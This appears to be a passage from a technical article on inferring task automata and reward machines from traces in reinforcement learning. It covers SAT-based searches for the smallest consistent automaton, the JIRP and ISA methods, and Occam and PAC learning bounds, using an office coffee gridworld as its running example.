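# Simplicity as a tie-breaker: choosing among task automata that fit the same traces

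## Task automata and why traces do not settle them

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and determines whether an agent has completed a task, or how much reward it should receive. Task automata are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, mention a medical procedure whose steps must come in the right order, and a room that one can enter only if one already has the key. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express tasks like these, but a task automaton can because its state summarizes what has happened so far.

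Often nobody has written the automaton down, so a learner has to infer it from recorded episodes. A finite set of episodes almost always fits many automata. The usual response is to choose one with the fewest states, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

### States, events and rewards

The most basic task automaton is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of events, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of a state and an event. One state is the initial state, and some states are accepting. A word is a finite sequence of events. To read a word, the DFA starts in the initial state and takes one transition per event. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. The set of words it accepts is its language.

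The running example comes from the office gridworld of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*. An agent moves around a grid that contains coffee, an office and some decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Write c for picking up coffee, o for reaching the office and d for stepping on a decoration. The designer wants coffee, then the office, with no d before that. Four states are enough:

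| State | on c | on o | on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet (initial) | has coffee | nothing yet | trap |
| has coffee | has coffee | done | trap |
| done (accepting) | done | done | done |
| trap | trap | trap | trap |

"Done" is absorbing, meaning no event leads out of it, so a completed task stays complete. "Trap" is also absorbing, but rejecting, which is how a DFA encodes a prohibition. The machine accepts "co", "oco" and "ccod" and rejects "c", "oc" and "cdo". No DFA with fewer states accepts the same language.

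*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) contains nearly the same four-state automaton for this task, with an extra edge for when coffee and office share a tile and both events occur at once. In general, each letter of the alphabet is the set of propositions that are true at one moment, so three propositions give eight letters. The example here allows only one event at a time and skips steps where nothing happens.

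A reward machine assigns numbers to transitions instead of marking states as accepting. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function, and an output function that assigns a real number to each pair of a state and an input. (Toro Icarte and colleagues call this kind "simple"; their broader definition lets each state output a reward function.) For the coffee task, the machine outputs 1 on the step from "has coffee" to "done" and 0 on every other step. The two formalisms can be combined, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), whose reward machines have an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

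The agent learns to earn the machine's rewards or bring it to an accepting state, so the machine serves as its objective. The machine also serves as the agent's memory. The agent chooses each action based on its position in the grid and the machine's current state, so it heads for the office only when that state is "has coffee". If a learner infers the wrong machine, the agent can end up with a wrong goal and a wrong record of its progress.

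### What it means to fit a trace

A trace is the sequence of events an agent observed in one episode, with its label or rewards. A machine is consistent with a set of traces if it gives each trace its observed label or reward sequence. A consistent DFA accepts the words labelled "accept" and rejects those labelled "reject". For reward machines, Xu and colleagues write a trace as a pair (λ, ρ) of an event sequence and a reward sequence. A reward machine H is consistent with the trace when H(λ) = ρ, so it must give the right reward at every step, not just the right total.

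Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a finer test that sorts traces into those that reached the goal, those that hit a dead end, and those that stopped before doing either. Their automaton must accept the goal traces, send the dead-end traces to an absorbing rejecting state, and do neither with the incomplete ones. Rejection is a stronger condition here than in a plain DFA, which also rejects "c" even though that trace can still be extended to reach the goal.

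Requiring an automaton to match the traces exactly assumes that the data are clean. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that an ordinary reward machine outputs one fixed number per transition and so cannot reproduce a noisy reward. Weighing a machine's size against its errors requires a different method, two-part codes.

With clean data, consistency is easy to achieve. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, describes the standard construction, a tree with one state for each prefix of each observed string, in which the state at the end of each string carries that string's label. The tree is a DFA that always fits the sample and grows only linearly with it, but it gives no useful prediction for any other string. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) makes the same point about an automaton that accepts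 exactly the positive examples.

Consistency alone is therefore not enough to choose an automaton. According to Merrill, the usual next step is to look for the smallest consistent DFA in the hope that it will generalise. Finding it is computationally hard, though solvers can handle moderate sizes. Xu and colleagues likewise require the smallest consistent reward machine. They call this an Occam's razor strategy, and their proof that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy depends on it.

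### 1,458 smallest machines

In a small sample from the coffee task, the word "co" has the label "accept", while the empty word (nothing has happened yet), "c" and "o" have the label "reject". How few states can a DFA consistent with this sample have?

The machine starts in state S, reaches state C after "c", and reaches state A after "co". A is accepting while S and C are rejecting, so A differs from both. If S and C were the same state, "o" would lead to the same state as "co". But the machine must accept "co" and reject "o", so S and C are different and the machine has at least three states.

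Three also suffice. The sample fixes some of the transitions and leaves the rest open:

| State | on c | on o | on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (initial, rejecting) | C | S or C | any of 3 |
| C (rejecting) | any of 3 | A | any of 3 |
| A (accepting) | any of 3 | any of 3 | any of 3 |

The event o cannot lead from S to A because the sample rejects "o", so that transition has two possible targets. Each of the three other open transitions out of S and C has three possible targets, and the three transitions out of A can be filled in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 27 = 1,458 combinations.

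These are 1,458 different tasks. In each machine, every state is reachable and no two states are interchangeable: A accepts while S and C reject, and the event o leads to acceptance from C but not from S. A DFA with those two properties is the smallest for its language, and the smallest DFA for a language is unique up to the names of its states. The words that reach S, C and A fix those names, so different tables always define different languages.

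Some of the candidates are sensible. One accepts any word in which an o follows a c, and ignores decorations. Another is the same except that d leads from C back to S, as if the agent spilled its coffee and had to fetch another. A third sends S to A on d, so breaking a decoration completes the task immediately. All three have three states and agree with all four labels. The designer's machine is not on the list because it has four states. The machine that accepts only "co" also has four, so counting states cannot separate the two.

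A language has a unique smallest DFA, but a sample of traces can have a great many smallest machines that fit it. The two cases are easy to confuse, so Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, call a machine "minimal" if it has the fewest states among machines with identical behaviour, and "smallest" if it has the fewest among all machines that fit the traces. Xu and colleagues use "minimal" in the second sense, as is common in work on reward machines. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) includes the non-uniqueness in its definition of the learning problem.

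The number 1,458 depends on modelling choices. If "done" must be absorbing, the 27 choices in the row of A reduce to one, which leaves 54 machines. If instead the letters are sets of propositions, as in the formal definitions, 2 × 3²¹ three-state machines (about 21 billion) fit the same sample.

Most of the freedom comes from transitions that the sample never uses. Reading the four words uses only three of the nine transitions, and the other six can lead to any state. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, wrote a program to list every smallest DFA for a sample. To avoid listing each variant separately, they made every unused transition loop back to its own state. This convention would reduce the 1,458 machines to two. One requires coffee and then the office, and the other also accepts two visits to the office with no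 coffee. The convention is also a rule for choosing, since using it means guessing that an event changes nothing until the data show otherwise.

Ties persist even under that convention. Ulyantsev and colleagues generated random samples over a two-letter alphabet from DFAs with N states, for N from 5 to 12, with 100 instances per setting. With 5N strings, between 77 and 100 instances had more than one smallest DFA, depending on N. This fell to between 25 and 52 with 10N strings, and between 5 and 20 with 25N strings. An agent early in its training, with a handful of mostly similar episodes, is probably closer to the 5N case.

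### Labels on words and labels on prefixes

How much a trace narrows the choice of automaton depends on which parts of it are labeled. A label on a whole word applies only to the complete episode, while a reward trace has a number at every step and so labels every non-empty prefix of the word.

Giantamidis and Tripakis make the difference between examples and traces precise with Moore machines, which are finite-state machines whose output depends only on the current state. A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. In their terms, an example is an input sequence with one output. A trace of n inputs comes with n + 1 outputs, the first for the empty word, so it contains n + 1 examples.

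*Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) puts labelled words and labelled prefixes in one format by marking each prefix as accepted, rejected or "maybe". A sample of labelled words is then a sample of labelled prefixes with most of the labels replaced by "maybe". Changing a "maybe" to "accepted" or "rejected" can only rule out machines that were consistent with the sample, so the smallest consistent machine either stays the same size or gets larger.

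The four labels of the running example come from just two episodes, "co" and "o", with a label on every prefix. If the learner had only the two final verdicts, accept "co" and reject "o", two states would be enough, and 16 two-state DFAs would fit. Eight of them accept "c", so they mark the task complete as soon as the agent picks up the coffee. The other eight accept the empty word, so they mark it complete before the agent has moved. The prefix labels rule out all 16, so the learner needs three states. The number of tied DFAs then grows from 16 to 1,458, because a larger machine has more transitions that the data do not determine.

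Reward machines have the same problem. If the learner receives the two episodes as reward traces, with rewards 0 and 1 for "co" and 0 for "o", the smallest reward machine that fits has two states. It needs no separate "done" state because the reward is attached to a transition. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, 256 two-state machines fit, all with different behaviour. If rewards can be any real number, infinitely many fit.

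With prefix labels, a 0 after a step that ruins the task still looks the same as a 0 after a harmless step. Only a dead-end label, of the kind Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use, distinguishes them directly.

### What more episodes cannot settle

More data would resolve some of this ambiguity. Learning theorists call a sample characteristic for a given algorithm and target if the algorithm recovers the target from that sample and still does so after more correct examples are added.

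No amount of experience in one environment can resolve the remaining ambiguity. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function. These machines agree on every attainable event sequence, meaning every sequence the environment can produce, but may differ on others. In a building without decorations, the designer's reward machine for the coffee task and the one that ignores d would always give the same rewards. They could differ only if the agent moved to a building with decorations.

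*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies a harder version, in which the learner sees how an optimal agent behaves but not the rewards. It proves that a finite amount of this information is enough to recover the true machine up to an equivalence class, whose members all induce the same behaviour in that environment. It then looks for a machine in that class with the fewest states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also hides the events from the learner. It calls the problem "ill-posed" for the same reason and defines its minimal machine the same way.

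A learner can also choose among machines by rules other than fewest states. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that sees only the room it is in. When the agent presses a button, a cookie appears at random in one of two rooms, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. The paper gives three machines that produce the same rewards but record different things in their states. A learner could choose the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, the one whose best policy earns the most reward, or the one whose states best predict the next observation. The smallest is of little use here because it doesn't record where the cookie might be, and the researchers built their learner on prediction. Their machine had to serve as memory for what the agent could not see, which is a different purpose from stating what the designer wanted.

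For that second job, the traces leave a set of candidate machines. The usual practice of minimising states narrows the set but may exclude the designer's machine. What rule should a learner use to pick one machine, and what justifies that rule?

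## How a solver finds the smallest consistent machine

Most learners search for a consistent machine with the fewest states. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a given sample is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The standard exact approach translates the problem into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds true/false values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

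### Writing the problem as a formula

Each formula covers one size n and can be satisfied exactly when a consistent DFA with n states exists. Ulyantsev and colleagues build on an encoding by Heule and Verwer, which starts from the prefix tree introduced earlier, with one node per prefix. Finding a DFA then means assigning each node one of the n states without creating a conflict.

Three kinds of true/false variable describe such an assignment. The variable x(v, q) is true if the prefix v ends in state q, y(a, p, q) is true if event a leads from state p to state q, and z(q) is true if state q is accepting. The constraints below relate these variables, where va is the prefix v followed by the event a.

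| Constraint | In terms of the variables |
|---|---|
| Each prefix ends in exactly one state | At least one of x(v, 1), …, x(v, n) is true, and no two are |
| Each event leads from each state to exactly one state | At least one of y(a, p, 1), …, y(a, p, n) is true, and no two are |
| Prefixes and transitions agree | x(v, p) and y(a, p, q) imply x(va, q); x(v, p) and x(va, q) imply y(a, p, q) |
| Labels are correct | If v has the label "accept", x(v, q) implies z(q); if it has the label "reject", x(v, q) implies not z(q) |

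The number of clauses (conditions in the formula) grows with n² times the number of nodes. For a tree of 10,000 nodes and a target of ten states, the formula has more than two million clauses.

The program builds the formula for n = 1, then 2, then 3, and stops at the first n for which the solver finds a solution. The y and z variables that are true in that solution describe the machine. The machine is as small as possible because the solver has already proved that every smaller size is impossible.

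The search can often skip the lowest sizes. Two nodes conflict if merging them would force an accepting node and a rejecting node together, so they can never share a state. If k nodes all conflict with one another, any consistent machine has at least k states. Ulyantsev and colleagues use a quick heuristic to look for a large group of such nodes and start the search at its size. They also add the conflicting pairs to the formula as extra clauses.

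### The coffee task, size by size

The four labelled words of the running example give a prefix tree with four nodes. The learner also needs an alphabet that contains d, since no trace includes it.

With n = 1, the single state would have to accept "co" and reject the empty word, so the formula has no solution.

With n = 2, there is again no solution, because the empty word, "c" and "co" need three different states (S, C and A in the earlier table). If state 1 is rejecting and state 2 accepting, "o" makes the transition variable y(o, 1, 1) true and "co" makes y(o, 1, 2) true, but the clauses forbid both being true.

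With n = 3, the formula has 42 variables and 130 clauses, and its solutions describe the 1,458 machines counted earlier.

Here the nodes for the empty word, "c" and "co" all conflict with one another, so the shortcut lets the search start at n = 3 and finish with one call to the solver.

The solver returns the first solution it finds, so its internal search order determines which of the 1,458 candidates it returns. The machine that requires coffee and then the office and the one that counts breaking a decoration as success both have three states, and the formula gives neither priority.

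Reward machines need only a small change to the encoding. These machines attach rewards to transitions, so variables for the reward on each transition replace z. For the same two episodes, n = 1 fails because event o would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1, and n = 2 succeeds. Xu and colleagues describe this search for reward machines and note that a binary search over n also works.

### Numbering the states

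State numbers are arbitrary, so swapping the numbers of C and A everywhere gives a different solution but the same machine. The formula as written allows every numbering, so a machine with n reachable states appears n! times among the solutions. The coffee sample therefore has 1,458 × 6 = 8,748 solutions. A machine with 20 reachable states appears about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ times.

The renumbered copies do little harm when a solution exists, since any copy will do. When there is no solution, as at every size below the final one, they slow the solver because it may have to refute the same failed candidate under many numberings.

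Removing the copies is called symmetry breaking. Ulyantsev and colleagues add clauses that allow only one numbering per machine, the one that a breadth-first search produces. The initial state is number 1. The search follows that state's transitions in alphabetical order of events and gives the next free number to each new state it meets. It then does the same from state 2, state 3 and so on. To encode this, they define the parent of a state as the lowest-numbered state with a transition to it. Every state except the first must have a parent with a lower number than its own. A state's parent can't have a higher number than the next state's parent, and states that share a parent must be numbered in the alphabetical order of the events that lead to them.

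In the coffee sample, c is the first event in the alphabet and always leads from S to C, so C is number 2 and A is number 3. Each machine now has one solution, and 1,458 solutions remain.

An older technique gives fixed numbers to the k mutually conflicting nodes before the search starts, which still leaves (n − k)! copies of each machine. Ulyantsev and colleagues compared this with breadth-first numbering on random samples drawn from DFAs with N states over two letters, with 50N strings per sample. At N = 13, the older technique averaged 1,146 seconds and breadth-first numbering averaged 196. From N = 14 on, the older technique solved fewer than half the samples within an hour, while breadth-first numbering averaged 903 seconds at N = 20.

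The same researchers also tested formulas with no solution, in a variant that allows a limited number of wrong labels. With five states and 1% wrong labels, proving that no machine exists took 257 seconds without symmetry breaking and 12 seconds with it.

Fixed numbering also makes it practical to list all the tied machines. After each solution, the program adds a clause that forbids that transition table and calls the solver again. Without fixed numbering, the solver could return the same machine n! times under different numberings.

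### Fewest states, then fewest rules

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a different kind of solver. Their method, ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), describes an automaton as a logic program, a list of if-then rules. The solver, ILASP, learns such programs from examples. ISA gives ILASP a fixed set of states, initially just the start, accepting and rejecting states, and ILASP looks for the smallest set of transition rules that handles every trace correctly. If no set does, ISA adds one state and tries again. ISA thus minimises the number of states first and breaks ties by the number of rules.

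Each edge carries a condition such as "coffee and not office". ISA assumes that the automaton stays in its current state if no outgoing edge applies. ILASP needs a limit on rule length in advance, which would cap the number of requirements in a condition. ISA avoids this cap by learning when an edge does *not* apply. For "coffee and not office", it learns two short rules, one blocking the edge when there is no coffee and one blocking it when there is an office. The four-state coffee automaton has five edges and nine blocking rules.

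The encoding also allows edges with no condition. For the four labels of the running example, the smallest rule set has two such edges, so any two events complete the task. An unfinished episode such as "cc" would rule out this automaton.

ISA also limits the number of edges between any two states, often to one. An edge can require several conditions at once but cannot express a choice between them, so a task that accepts either of two events at some point may need an extra state. ISA therefore finds the smallest automaton within that limit, which may be larger than the smallest DFA.

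The first version of the method broke only some of the symmetry. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) required each trace to visit states in increasing order of their numbers. This rule still allows renumbered copies of the same automaton when two states never lie on the same path. For example, if the agent must bring both coffee and mail, the states "has only coffee" and "has only mail" can swap numbers. The later version numbers states and edges in breadth-first order and proves that each automaton has exactly one such numbering.

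### Adding what the designer already knows

A designer often knows something about the task that the traces do not show, and can add it to the formula as extra clauses. For example, if completed tasks stay complete, z(q) implies y(a, q, q) for every event a. This constraint cuts the 1,458 coffee machines to 54.

Prior knowledge can also change the size of the machine the solver finds. Suppose the designer adds that d leads from the start to a rejecting state that no event leaves. None of the three states can be that state, because c leads out of S, o leads out of C, and A is accepting. The four labels alone did not rule out three states, but with this added fact the solver moves on to n = 4, where the designer's machine is among the solutions.

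Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use several restrictions of this kind. They can rule out automata with cycles, rule out edges conditioned only on events not happening, or leave out events irrelevant to the task. In the 2019 experiments, keeping only the relevant events cut solver time by 92% for the coffee-and-mail task. But a wrong restriction can exclude the correct automaton. For example, an automaton without cycles cannot represent a task in which breaking a decoration spills the coffee and sends the agent back for another cup.

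*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) assumes instead that the task combines several conditions, each with its own DFA. All the DFAs must accept each positive example, and at least one must reject each negative example. The encoding gives each DFA its own transition variables and breadth-first numbering. A solution then has one size per DFA, so choosing the smallest solution requires a rule for comparing lists of sizes.

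### Why the search asks for the smallest machine

JIRP (Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies), an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, learns the task and how to perform it at the same time. It keeps a hypothesis, which is its current guess at the reward machine, and a Q-function for each state of the hypothesis. A Q-function is a table that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. The agent acts on these estimates, with some random exploration. After each episode, JIRP compares the rewards the agent received with those the hypothesis predicts. If they differ, it stores the trace, finds a smallest reward machine that fits all stored traces, and starts learning the Q-functions again.

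Suppose JIRP starts the coffee task with a one-state machine that always gives a reward of 0. An episode "o" gets 0, as the machine predicts, so JIRP does not store it. An episode "co" gets 0 and then 1, which contradicts the machine, so JIRP stores it. The smallest machine that fits this one trace has a single state and gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the office. The next episode "o" contradicts this machine, and the smallest machine that fits both stored traces has two states.

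JIRP's convergence proof shows that this process stops. The true reward machine, A, always fits the stored traces because its rewards are the ones the agent observed, so a smallest consistent machine never has more states than A. JIRP also never returns to a machine it has dropped, because every later hypothesis must fit the stored traces, including the one that refuted that machine. Only finitely many machines have no more states than A, so JIRP eventually stops changing its hypothesis.

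One step of the proof needs more care. Xu and colleagues let a reward machine output any real number, so there are infinitely many machines even with one state. The argument works if the learner uses only rewards that the environment gives, because a finite true machine outputs only finitely many.

The proof gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes. With three events and rewards of 0 or 1, there are (2n)³ⁿ ways to fill in a machine with n states. That is 4,096 for two states, about ten million for three and about 69 billion for four.

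Without a limit on size, a learner could store the prefix tree itself and predict 0 for anything new. The episode "co" would refute its first guess, "cco" the second, "ccco" the third, and so on until the tree covered every possible episode.

The argument uses minimality only to keep the list of candidates finite. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove a similar result for ISA by assuming a finite set of possible automata, and their proof makes no assumption about which consistent automaton the learner picks. A learner that always chose the *largest* consistent machine with at most ten states would also eventually stop changing its choice, provided the true machine had no more than ten. The advantage of choosing the smallest is that the learner does not need to know a size limit in advance. The theorem is therefore weak support for Occam's razor, because it shows that the rule does no harm in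 the long run but does not address whether the smallest machine is likely to be right after twenty episodes.

### How long the episodes must be

JIRP's last hypothesis could still be wrong if the mistake only showed up in sequences longer than any episode. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues calculate the maximum length of the shortest sequence that would reveal a mistake.

An environment with |M| states can be treated as an automaton that accepts exactly the attainable event sequences. Different positions can produce the same events, so one event sequence may lead to several positions. Turning this automaton into a DFA can therefore require one state for every set of positions, up to 2^|M|. Each reward machine is also turned into a DFA that checks event-reward pairs, which takes one extra state for wrong rewards. Combining the environment's DFA with A's gives at most 2^|M| × (|A| + 1) states,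 and the same bound holds for the hypothesis because it is no larger than A.

Two DFAs with different languages always disagree on some word shorter than the sum of their sizes. If the hypothesis and A disagree on any attainable sequence, they therefore disagree on one of at most

2^(|M|+1) × (|A| + 1) − 1

steps. The proof requires episodes at least this long. Random exploration gives every attainable path a positive probability, so the agent would eventually follow a revealing one and refute the hypothesis. That contradicts the assumption that it was the last, so the final hypothesis agrees with A on every attainable sequence. Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy.

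The required episode length grows exponentially with the number of environment states. For an environment with 10 states and a four-state machine, it is 2¹¹ × 5 − 1 = 10,239 steps. The office grid in the experiments has 9 × 12 = 108 cells, which gives about 3 × 10³³ steps. At a million steps per second, a single episode would last about 10²⁰ years. Xu and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps.

One can avoid the exponential, however, by following a single path instead of tracking every set of positions. At each step, one records the agent's position, the state of the hypothesis and the state of A, which have at most |M| × |A|² combinations. A shortest path to a disagreement never repeats a combination, so if a disagreement exists, one must appear within that many steps. The bound is 160 steps for the small environment and 1,728 for the office grid. The episodes in the experiment were shorter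 than this, but not drastically.

Long episodes do not make the search fast. If the agent explores at random 10% of the time and has four actions, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 40 chance of taking any particular action at each step, or about 10⁻³² per episode for a specific path of 20 steps. The true probability is often much higher because the learned policy may already lead in the right direction, but the theorem does not depend on that.

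### When the exact search is too slow

Xu and colleagues did not use the exact search in their experiments, because SAT solvers do not scale to large problems. They adapted RPNI, a greedy method that starts from the prefix tree and merges pairs of states. It keeps each merge that is consistent with the traces and undoes the others. When no more merges are possible, it directs any missing transitions to a sink state with a fixed output. RPNI runs in time polynomial in the size of the sample.

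The result fits the traces but may not be the smallest machine. On the coffee episodes, merging reduces the tree to two states and leaves three transitions undefined. Sending those transitions to a sink state adds a third state, although two are enough. Xu and colleagues say that the convergence guarantee no longer holds with this method, though the learned policies usually still reached the optimum.

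JIRP can take two other shortcuts and keep the guarantee. It can collect several traces that contradict its current machine before it searches for a new one. It can also carry over Q-functions from a state in the old machine to a state in the new one if both states give the same rewards for every future sequence of events.

### When the events are uncertain

All of these methods assume that the agent knows which events happened. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its agent has imperfect sensors and keeps a probability for each event at each location. The agent updates these probabilities as it explores, and treats an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5.

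Wrong labels can make the search impossible. In an example from Verginis and colleagues, set in a ten-cell office, the agent wrongly believes that the cell next to the office is also an office. It stands in that cell with the coffee. If it steps into the real office, it sees "office" twice in a row and earns 1. If it could stay in place, it would also see "office" twice in a row but earn 0. No reward machine can give different rewards for the same events, so, as Verginis and colleagues point out, none can express the task with these mistaken labels. The solver would therefore fail at every n.

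The algorithm provably still finds a machine equivalent to the true one under two conditions. From some point on, the estimated events must match the real ones with probability above 0.5. As in JIRP, the episodes must also be longer than a constant that depends on the sizes of the environment and the machine.

### Practical reasons to prefer few states

Small machines also leave the agent fewer values to learn. In the office grid, each machine state has its own Q-function with 108 × 4 = 432 entries, one for each pair of cell and action. A four-state machine needs 1,728 entries, while a prefix tree with 10,000 nodes would need more than four million. Xu and colleagues prove that states with the same future rewards have the same optimal Q-function, so duplicate states make the agent learn the same values twice.

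Each language has only one smallest DFA, up to the names of its states, and breadth-first numbering fixes those names. Two learners that have found the same language therefore produce identical tables, which makes their results easy to compare.

A person can also read a small machine. The designer can check every transition in a four-state table by hand and notice, for example, that d completes the task. That check may be the most useful practical benefit when the smallest machine is wrong, because the designer can reject the machine before the agent acts on it.

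## What Occam learning theory guarantees about small consistent automata

JIRP's convergence proof does not show whether the smallest consistent machine is likely to be right after twenty episodes. Occam learning theory, a branch of computational learning theory from the 1980s, deals with such finite samples. Its theorems give a number of examples after which a machine that fits them is probably close to the true one. A learner that considers fewer machines needs fewer examples, whether or not those machines are simple. The theorems therefore do not prove Occam's razor, although people often cite them as proof.

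### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard model of learning from a finite sample is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It assumes a target, here the designer's machine, and a fixed probability distribution over words. The learner receives m examples, which are words drawn independently from that distribution and labeled by the target, and outputs a hypothesis. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new word from the same distribution.

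No learner can guarantee zero error, because rare words may be missing from the sample, and no learner can rule out an unlucky sample. The model therefore requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a machine that mislabels at most a tenth of new words. A class of machines is PAC learnable if one learner can do this for every target in the class, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ, given enough examples. Computer scientists usually also require that the sample size and running time grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, word length and target size.

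### A bound for any finite class

If the class of candidate machines is finite, a short argument gives a sufficient number of examples. Kearns and Vazirani (1994) present this argument in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* as follows.

Fix a finite class H before looking at the sample, and call a machine in H bad if its error is above ε. A bad machine agrees with the label of one random word with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad machines, so the probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this probability is no more than δ whenever

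m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that *every* machine in H that fits the sample has error at most ε. Li, Tromp and Vitányi give the bound in this form in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the number of candidates adds only ln 2/ε examples, or about 7 when ε is 0.1. The ln |H| term appears because the learner picks its machine after seeing the data, and a larger class makes it more likely that some bad machine fits by luck. For a single machine chosen beforehand, ln |H| is zero, so a designer who already has a candidate can test it on 30 fresh examples and get the same assurance without relying on simplicity.

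### Counting automata

A DFA with n states over k events has a transition table with kn entries. Each entry can be any of n states, and each state can be accepting or rejecting. If state 1 is always the initial state, there are n^(kn) × 2^n such machines. Some of them have unreachable states, so the class also covers every language that a smaller DFA accepts. If the designer's machine has at most n states, a smallest consistent machine does too, and the bound applies to it.

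For the coffee task, n = 4 and k = 3, which gives 4¹² × 2⁴ = 2²⁸ machines. A table from this class takes 28 bits to write down, and 225 examples suffice for 10% error with 95% confidence. The same calculation for other sizes gives these figures:

| States | Events | Bits per machine | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 17.3 | 150 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 | 225 |
| 10 | 3 | 109.7 | 791 |
| 4 | 8 | 68 | 502 |
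| 4 | 64 | 516 | 3,607 |
| 32 | 3 | 512 | 3,579 |

Alphabet size can affect the number of examples needed more than the number of states does. Six propositions give 64 possible events, and a four-state machine over those events needs about as many examples as a 32-state machine over three events. Dropping three irrelevant propositions leaves eight events and reduces the number of examples the four-state machine needs from 3,607 to 502.

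Restricting the form of the transitions also reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose each state has at most three outgoing edges in a fixed order of priority, each edge requires some propositions to be true and others false, and the machine stays in its current state when no edge's condition holds. There are 3⁶ = 729 such conditions over six propositions. The class then has at most (729 × 4)¹² × 2⁴ machines, so specifying one takes about 142 bits, and 1,016 examples suffice. The rule-based automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues have roughly this form.

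The count includes copies of the same machine with its states renumbered. Removing them from the class of four-state machines over three events would reduce the 225 examples by only about 20.

Traces are also harder to handle because the labels on the prefixes of one episode are not independent draws. The proof still works if one counts a whole episode as a single example and defines the error as the probability that the machine gets at least one step of a new episode wrong. The designer's reward machine for the coffee task needs three states, since "done" and "trap" both give 0 forever and can be merged. 192 episodes suffice for the roughly ten million three-state reward machines counted in the previous section.

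The running example has two episodes. Even if its four labels counted as independent examples, the formula would bound the error of a four-state machine only at 560%, which is uninformative. The bounds are pessimistic because they must hold for every distribution. A learner may do well in practice with far fewer examples than they require, but the theory does not guarantee this for an agent with only a handful of episodes.

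### Occam algorithms

The bound covers the exact search for a smallest machine, but that search can take exponential time. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that a learner can stop well short of the smallest hypothesis and still learn. Their definition uses the length of a hypothesis in bits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, restate it: an Occam algorithm has two constants, p ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1, and for any sample of m examples from a target of at most s bits, it

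- outputs a consistent hypothesis of at most s^p × m^α bits, and
- runs in time polynomial in the length of the sample.

The theorem is that any class with an Occam algorithm is PAC learnable in polynomial time. The proof reuses the finite-class bound. The algorithm can output about 2^(s^p × m^α) different hypotheses at most, so it is enough that

εm ≥ s^p × m^α × ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

Because α is below 1, the left side eventually outgrows the right. Making each term on the right at most half of εm gives the sample size that Li and colleagues quote, the larger of

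(2/ε) ln(1/δ) and (2 ln 2 × s^p / ε)^(1/(1−α)).

A learner that always finds the shortest consistent table has p = 1 and α = 0. With s = 28 and the same tolerances as before, the formula gives 389 examples. This is more than the earlier 225 because of the crude split into halves. If the learner's output may grow with the square root of the sample size (α = 0.5), the number rises to about 150,000, and at α = 0.9 it exceeds 10²⁵.

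The condition α < 1 rules out memorisation. Kearns and Vazirani point out that a learner can always store the whole sample in a table and answer "no" to everything else, which takes a number of bits proportional to m. The prefix tree is the automaton version of that table. An Occam algorithm must instead output a hypothesis whose description is much shorter than m bits. This hypothesis compresses the m labels, because they can be recovered from it and the unlabelled words.

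### The converse

Blumer and colleagues proved that compression is sufficient for learning. In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1990), Board and Pitt proved a converse for many natural classes: if such a class is PAC learnable in polynomial time, it has a randomised Occam algorithm. Their proof needs the class to be closed under exception lists, meaning that a fast procedure can take any machine and any finite list of words and produce a machine that gives the opposite label on exactly those words. DFAs over a fixed alphabet have this property. The procedure builds a prefix tree for the exceptional words and returns to the machine's original states as soon as a word leaves the tree, which adds at most one state per prefix.

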